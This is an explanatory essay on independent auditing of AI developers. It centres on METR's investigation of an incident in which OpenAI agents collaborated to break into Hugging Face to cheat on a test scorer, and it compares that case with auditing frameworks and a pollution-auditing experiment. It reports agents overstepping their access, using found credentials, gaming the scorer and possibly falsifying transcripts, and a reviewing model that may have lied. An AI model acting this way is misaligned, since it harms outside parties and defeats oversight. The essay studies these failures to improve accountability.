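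METR had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack when it was busiest. The model classified 97 of them as interested in the scorer, 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' records, and 21 as wanting to help other agents. Interest in the scorer was the main motive for about 60%, and interest in solutions or records was the main motive for about 30%. Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR found a few agents that considered alerting a human, but none that tried.

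The percentages are rough, because the investigators had no time to check the classifications carefully and the two main motives were often hard to tell apart. A larger problem is that the investigators delegated most of the reading to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, because many transcripts were too long for people to read. About 5% of the attacking agents were copies of that model. METR noticed that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about, and couldn't rule out that it had lied.

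This matters most for the finding that agents rarely tried to deceive people. A biased reader could have missed such attempts, and the agents might have falsified transcripts in subtler ways than METR detected. The finding that hundreds of agents cooperated in the attack is much more secure, because the messages they exchanged also support it.

### OpenAI's account

OpenAI published its own account on the same day. METR had not seen it beforehand and did not check its claims. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls attempts to look up solutions online "a primary driver" of the incident, while METR puts learning about the scorer first. The two accounts differ mostly in emphasis, since OpenAI also reports that beliefs about the scorer kept many agents attacking Hugging Face days after they had found the right code. They also differ on smaller facts, as METR describes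 an agent finding two working Hugging Face credentials on July 10 and OpenAI counts 14.

OpenAI also covers much of what METR's terms excluded. It found that attempts to probe hidden files and systems became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that training reinforced this behaviour. In late May, one of its teams noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not grasp the significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from the company's technical report that it missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

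These admissions are fairly credible because they embarrass OpenAI, but its more favourable claims need more support. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring system, which did not run on these tests, would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. But the company had improved its monitoring using what it learned from this incident, so the estimate is weak evidence that the system would catch a different one. OpenAI also found that ChatGPT's standard instructions and surrounding software can reduce a model's tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. An outside auditor could test both claims, but METR's agreement didn't cover them. Readers therefore have to rely largely on OpenAI, as they do on Anthropic for its assessment of its own models' break-ins.

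METR itself has proposed that future investigations go further by examining whether particular training runs caused the misbehaviour and whether the developer's fixes would address the causes, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR acknowledges that this could take weeks or months.

### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit supports. At the lower levels, auditors depend more on information from the company and can mainly assess one particular system, while at the higher levels they take less for granted and examine the whole organisation. Three of the paper's many authors work at METR.

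Suppose a developer claims to monitor every internal test of its agents, which OpenAI could not truthfully have claimed in July. The last column of the table gives examples of how the developer might still deceive an auditor about its monitoring.

| Level | What the auditor sees | What it takes on the company's word | A deception that could succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, the best current practice as of January 2026 | Mainly one system, with some private information | Much of what it knows about that system | The company shows that it monitors some tests and doesn't mention the others. |
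| AAL-2, a near-term goal for the leading companies | More private information, and more of the company as a whole | Less, because it can compare statements with records | The company hides an entire project or alters records before handing them over. |
| AAL-3, not yet feasible | The full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | Few assumptions | Several teams coordinate to produce consistent false records. |
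| AAL-4, not yet feasible | Enough to rule out significant deception | Nothing that could change an important conclusion | Only one too small to matter. |

METR's investigation best fits AAL-1. METR's access to raw reasoning and private messages was closer to AAL-2, but it studied one incident within dates that OpenAI chose. It also accepted OpenAI's word on several points, including that nobody had edited the transcripts and that no critical step was missing from the period between June 26 and July 6. The test with sampled messages could reveal missing transcripts, but not something missing from both the messages and the transcripts, since OpenAI supplied both.

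The investigation clearly falls short of AAL-4, because METR could not have ruled out significant deception by OpenAI. The investigation's scope was also too narrow for AAL-3. It is less clear whether it reached AAL-1 or AAL-2. Brundage and colleagues designed the scale for audits of a company's safety and security, so it doesn't quite fit an investigation of a single incident.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

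METR declined a fee, but in many industries companies choose and pay their own auditors. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested what happens when that changes. Since 1996 the state has required many heavily polluting factories to hire an auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollution and reports to the regulator.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on a two-year trial that covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. They randomly selected 240 plants to keep the usual system, in which each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The other 233 had a new system with four changes:

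- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover the cost of proper measurements.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to re-check a random 20% of the auditor's readings.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the re-checks earned more.

Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in the air. Re-checks of the same plants found that 59% did. Auditors reported 73% of readings as between 75% and 100% of the limit, but only 19% of the re-check readings fell in that range. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000, so some auditors probably never took the measurements.

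Across all pollutants, about 29% of readings under the usual system falsely showed that a plant was within the limit. The new system lowered this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. The plants responded by cutting their average emissions by 0.21 standard deviations.

Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time tended to report higher pollution at plants the researchers had assigned to them than at plants that had hired them, so the improvement didn't come only from using more honest firms. Gujarat already certified its auditors, limited how long a firm could audit the same plant, and could strike off anyone who filed false reports. These rules had achieved little while hardly anyone re-checked the readings.

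### From factories to AI companies

The experiment is strong evidence that auditors can become unreliable when the companies they audit choose them, pay them and face little independent checking. Duflo and colleagues introduced the reforms as a package, so the experiment is weaker evidence for any single one, though they found some non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped by itself. They also warn that the results may not apply to other industries.

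AI differs from factory pollution in several ways that affect the remedy. In the first year of the experiment, 42 audit firms were working in the two regions, enough to make random assignment meaningful. Far fewer organisations can examine a leading AI developer, and Brundage and colleagues list a shortage of auditors among the main obstacles to their plan. Central payment would also have done little to reduce METR's dependence on OpenAI, because METR took no fee but relied on the company for access. A legal right to see the data would address that dependence more directly.

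Re-checks are harder to apply to AI companies. Pollution is a physical quantity with a legal limit, and a second engineer can measure it again ten days later. A second team could also re-check some facts about an AI company, by repeating a fixed test or counting how many internal tests had monitoring switched on. But no instrument measures whether agents "rarely" tried to deceive people, and two careful investigators might disagree about it. Gujarat's auditors also arranged their visits in advance, so a plant could run more cleanly on the day, much as a model may behave better when it recognises a test.

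The chance of catching a dishonest auditor also depends on how many false findings could be re-checked. If an auditor falsifies ten readings and each has a 20% chance of a re-check, the chance that at least one is re-checked is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%. If an AI auditor writes one report a year and reviewers re-examine 20% of reports, a false report has an 80% chance of escaping review. Reviewers of AI audits would therefore do better to sample several findings from every report than to examine a few reports in full.

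Brundage and colleagues also recommend that auditors disclose their financial ties to the companies they audit, that standard terms prevent companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor, and that people who move between a company and an auditor wait before working on related matters. They want research into ways of paying auditors that would make them less dependent on the companies.

### Who checks the auditor?

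Relying on an auditor can seem only to change whom a customer has to trust. A customer who doubts OpenAI's word needs a reason to accept METR's, and whoever gives her that reason might also be mistaken or dishonest. In Gujarat, engineering colleges checked the auditors, but the colleges could also have made mistakes. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that oversees accounting firms in the United States. This new body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, but someone would then have to check the new body.

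This objection shows that no number of auditors can make trust unnecessary, but auditors can still reduce the customer's risk. Suppose a company fails to report 20% of its serious faults, and an auditor working independently misses 20% of them. Only 4% of faults escape both, and a third independent check of the same quality would reduce that to 0.8%. The customer would be falsely reassured only if several unconnected parties all erred together. Wheeler's defence against an altered compiler relies on the same idea.

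Re-checks help even if nobody checks the re-checker as thoroughly. Gujarat's colleges never made a living auditing this class of plant, so they had little to gain from reporting low pollution. The customer only needs to believe that the colleges had less reason to lie than the auditors did, not that they were more virtuous.

An auditor can also publish its methods. METR describes how it sampled messages, how it used AI to sort them and which mistakes it found. Readers can therefore see that the figures on motives depend on classifications the investigators hardly checked. But the transcripts remain private, so readers can't repeat the analysis the way they could rerun a Lean proof.

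Liability gives auditors their own reason to be careful, because they could lose their licences or have to pay damages. The Gujarat experience suggests this works only when someone is likely to discover false reports. Heavy liability could also drive away auditors, who are already scarce. Brundage and colleagues therefore want limited legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow established best practice.

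### Two auditors with the same data

The calculation above assumed that the auditors' mistakes were unrelated. They may not be if both auditors depend on the company for their evidence.

Suppose one agent did something seriously deceptive, and the only evidence is in its own transcript. Suppose also that the company gives the auditor 30% of the transcripts, roughly the share of activity in METR's first set. If that transcript is as likely as any other to be included, the auditor has a 30% chance of receiving it. If an auditor who receives it notices the deception 90% of the time, the overall chance of finding the deception is 0.3 × 0.9, or 27%.

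Now a second, equally good auditor examines the same selection. If it includes the transcript, the chance that at least one of the auditors notices is 99%, so the overall chance rises by less than 3 percentage points, to 0.3 × 0.99, or 29.7%.

The last column of the table is based on the assumptions that the customer originally thought there was a 50% chance that such a deception had occurred, and that the auditors never raise a false alarm.

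| Audit | Chance of finding the deception | Chance it occurred if the audit finds nothing |
|---|---|---|
| One auditor, 30% of transcripts | 27% | 42% |
| Two auditors, the same 30% | 30% | 41% |
| Two auditors, separate random samples of 30% | 47% | 35% |
| One auditor, 95% of transcripts | 86% | 13% |

A single auditor with nearly all the data does far better than two who share a small part of it. If the company had deliberately removed the transcript, auditors using its selection would not find it, however many there were. Two auditors who used the same AI model to read the transcripts might also overlook the same things, and the second would then add even less.

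METR's agreement with OpenAI is also limited evidence, because METR used OpenAI's data and model. Hugging Face is a better source of confirmation, since it was the victim and kept its own records. OpenAI ended the investigation period on July 13 because, it told METR, the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place that day. Hugging Face separately reported cutting off access on the same day, and the transcripts fit this.

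### What an audit supports and when it expires

An audit is weak evidence that any particular output is correct. METR's report doesn't help a patient judge whether ChatGPT's next answer about a drug will be correct. If an auditor measured how often such answers were wrong, she could form a reasonable expectation about similar questions, but she would still do better to check the drug's leaflet.

Customers can learn more about dispositions from audits, especially when auditors find something bad. METR's report is good evidence that these models, when given impossible tasks and reduced safeguards, would attack an outside company to cheat on a test. It is much weaker evidence of how they behave in ordinary products. Customers would learn less from a clean report, because auditors often miss hidden aims, even when researchers have planted them in a model.

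Claims about a developer's process are often the easiest for an auditor with access to verify, because a process leaves records. An auditor can check whether monitoring was running on a given date, who approved the restart of the tests on July 7, and what happened to the warning in May. METR's agreement excluded nearly all of this, so its report does little to help customers judge how carefully OpenAI runs its tests.

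METR's description of what the agents did in July won't go out of date, although new evidence could correct it. But it almost immediately began to lose value as a guide to OpenAI's current agents. By the time METR published, OpenAI had withdrawn the main model and started requiring monitoring when its more capable models use tools in training and evaluations. It was also preparing a new model called Astra. Some of these changes probably made OpenAI's agents safer, but METR had not examined them.

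Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit can become misleading within days or weeks. They want auditors to state the conditions each conclusion depends on, and the conclusion to lapse automatically when one of those conditions no longer holds. Auditors would periodically review slow-changing matters such as governance, do extra reviews after a new release or a serious incident, and use automated checks for things that can change overnight.

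An auditor might certify a medical chatbot on the condition that the developer keeps the same model and leaves monitoring switched on. If the developer replaced the model, the certificate should lapse that day, even if its printed expiry date were a year away. A patient who sees a safety certificate in an app therefore needs to know which version the auditor examined and whether the app still uses it.
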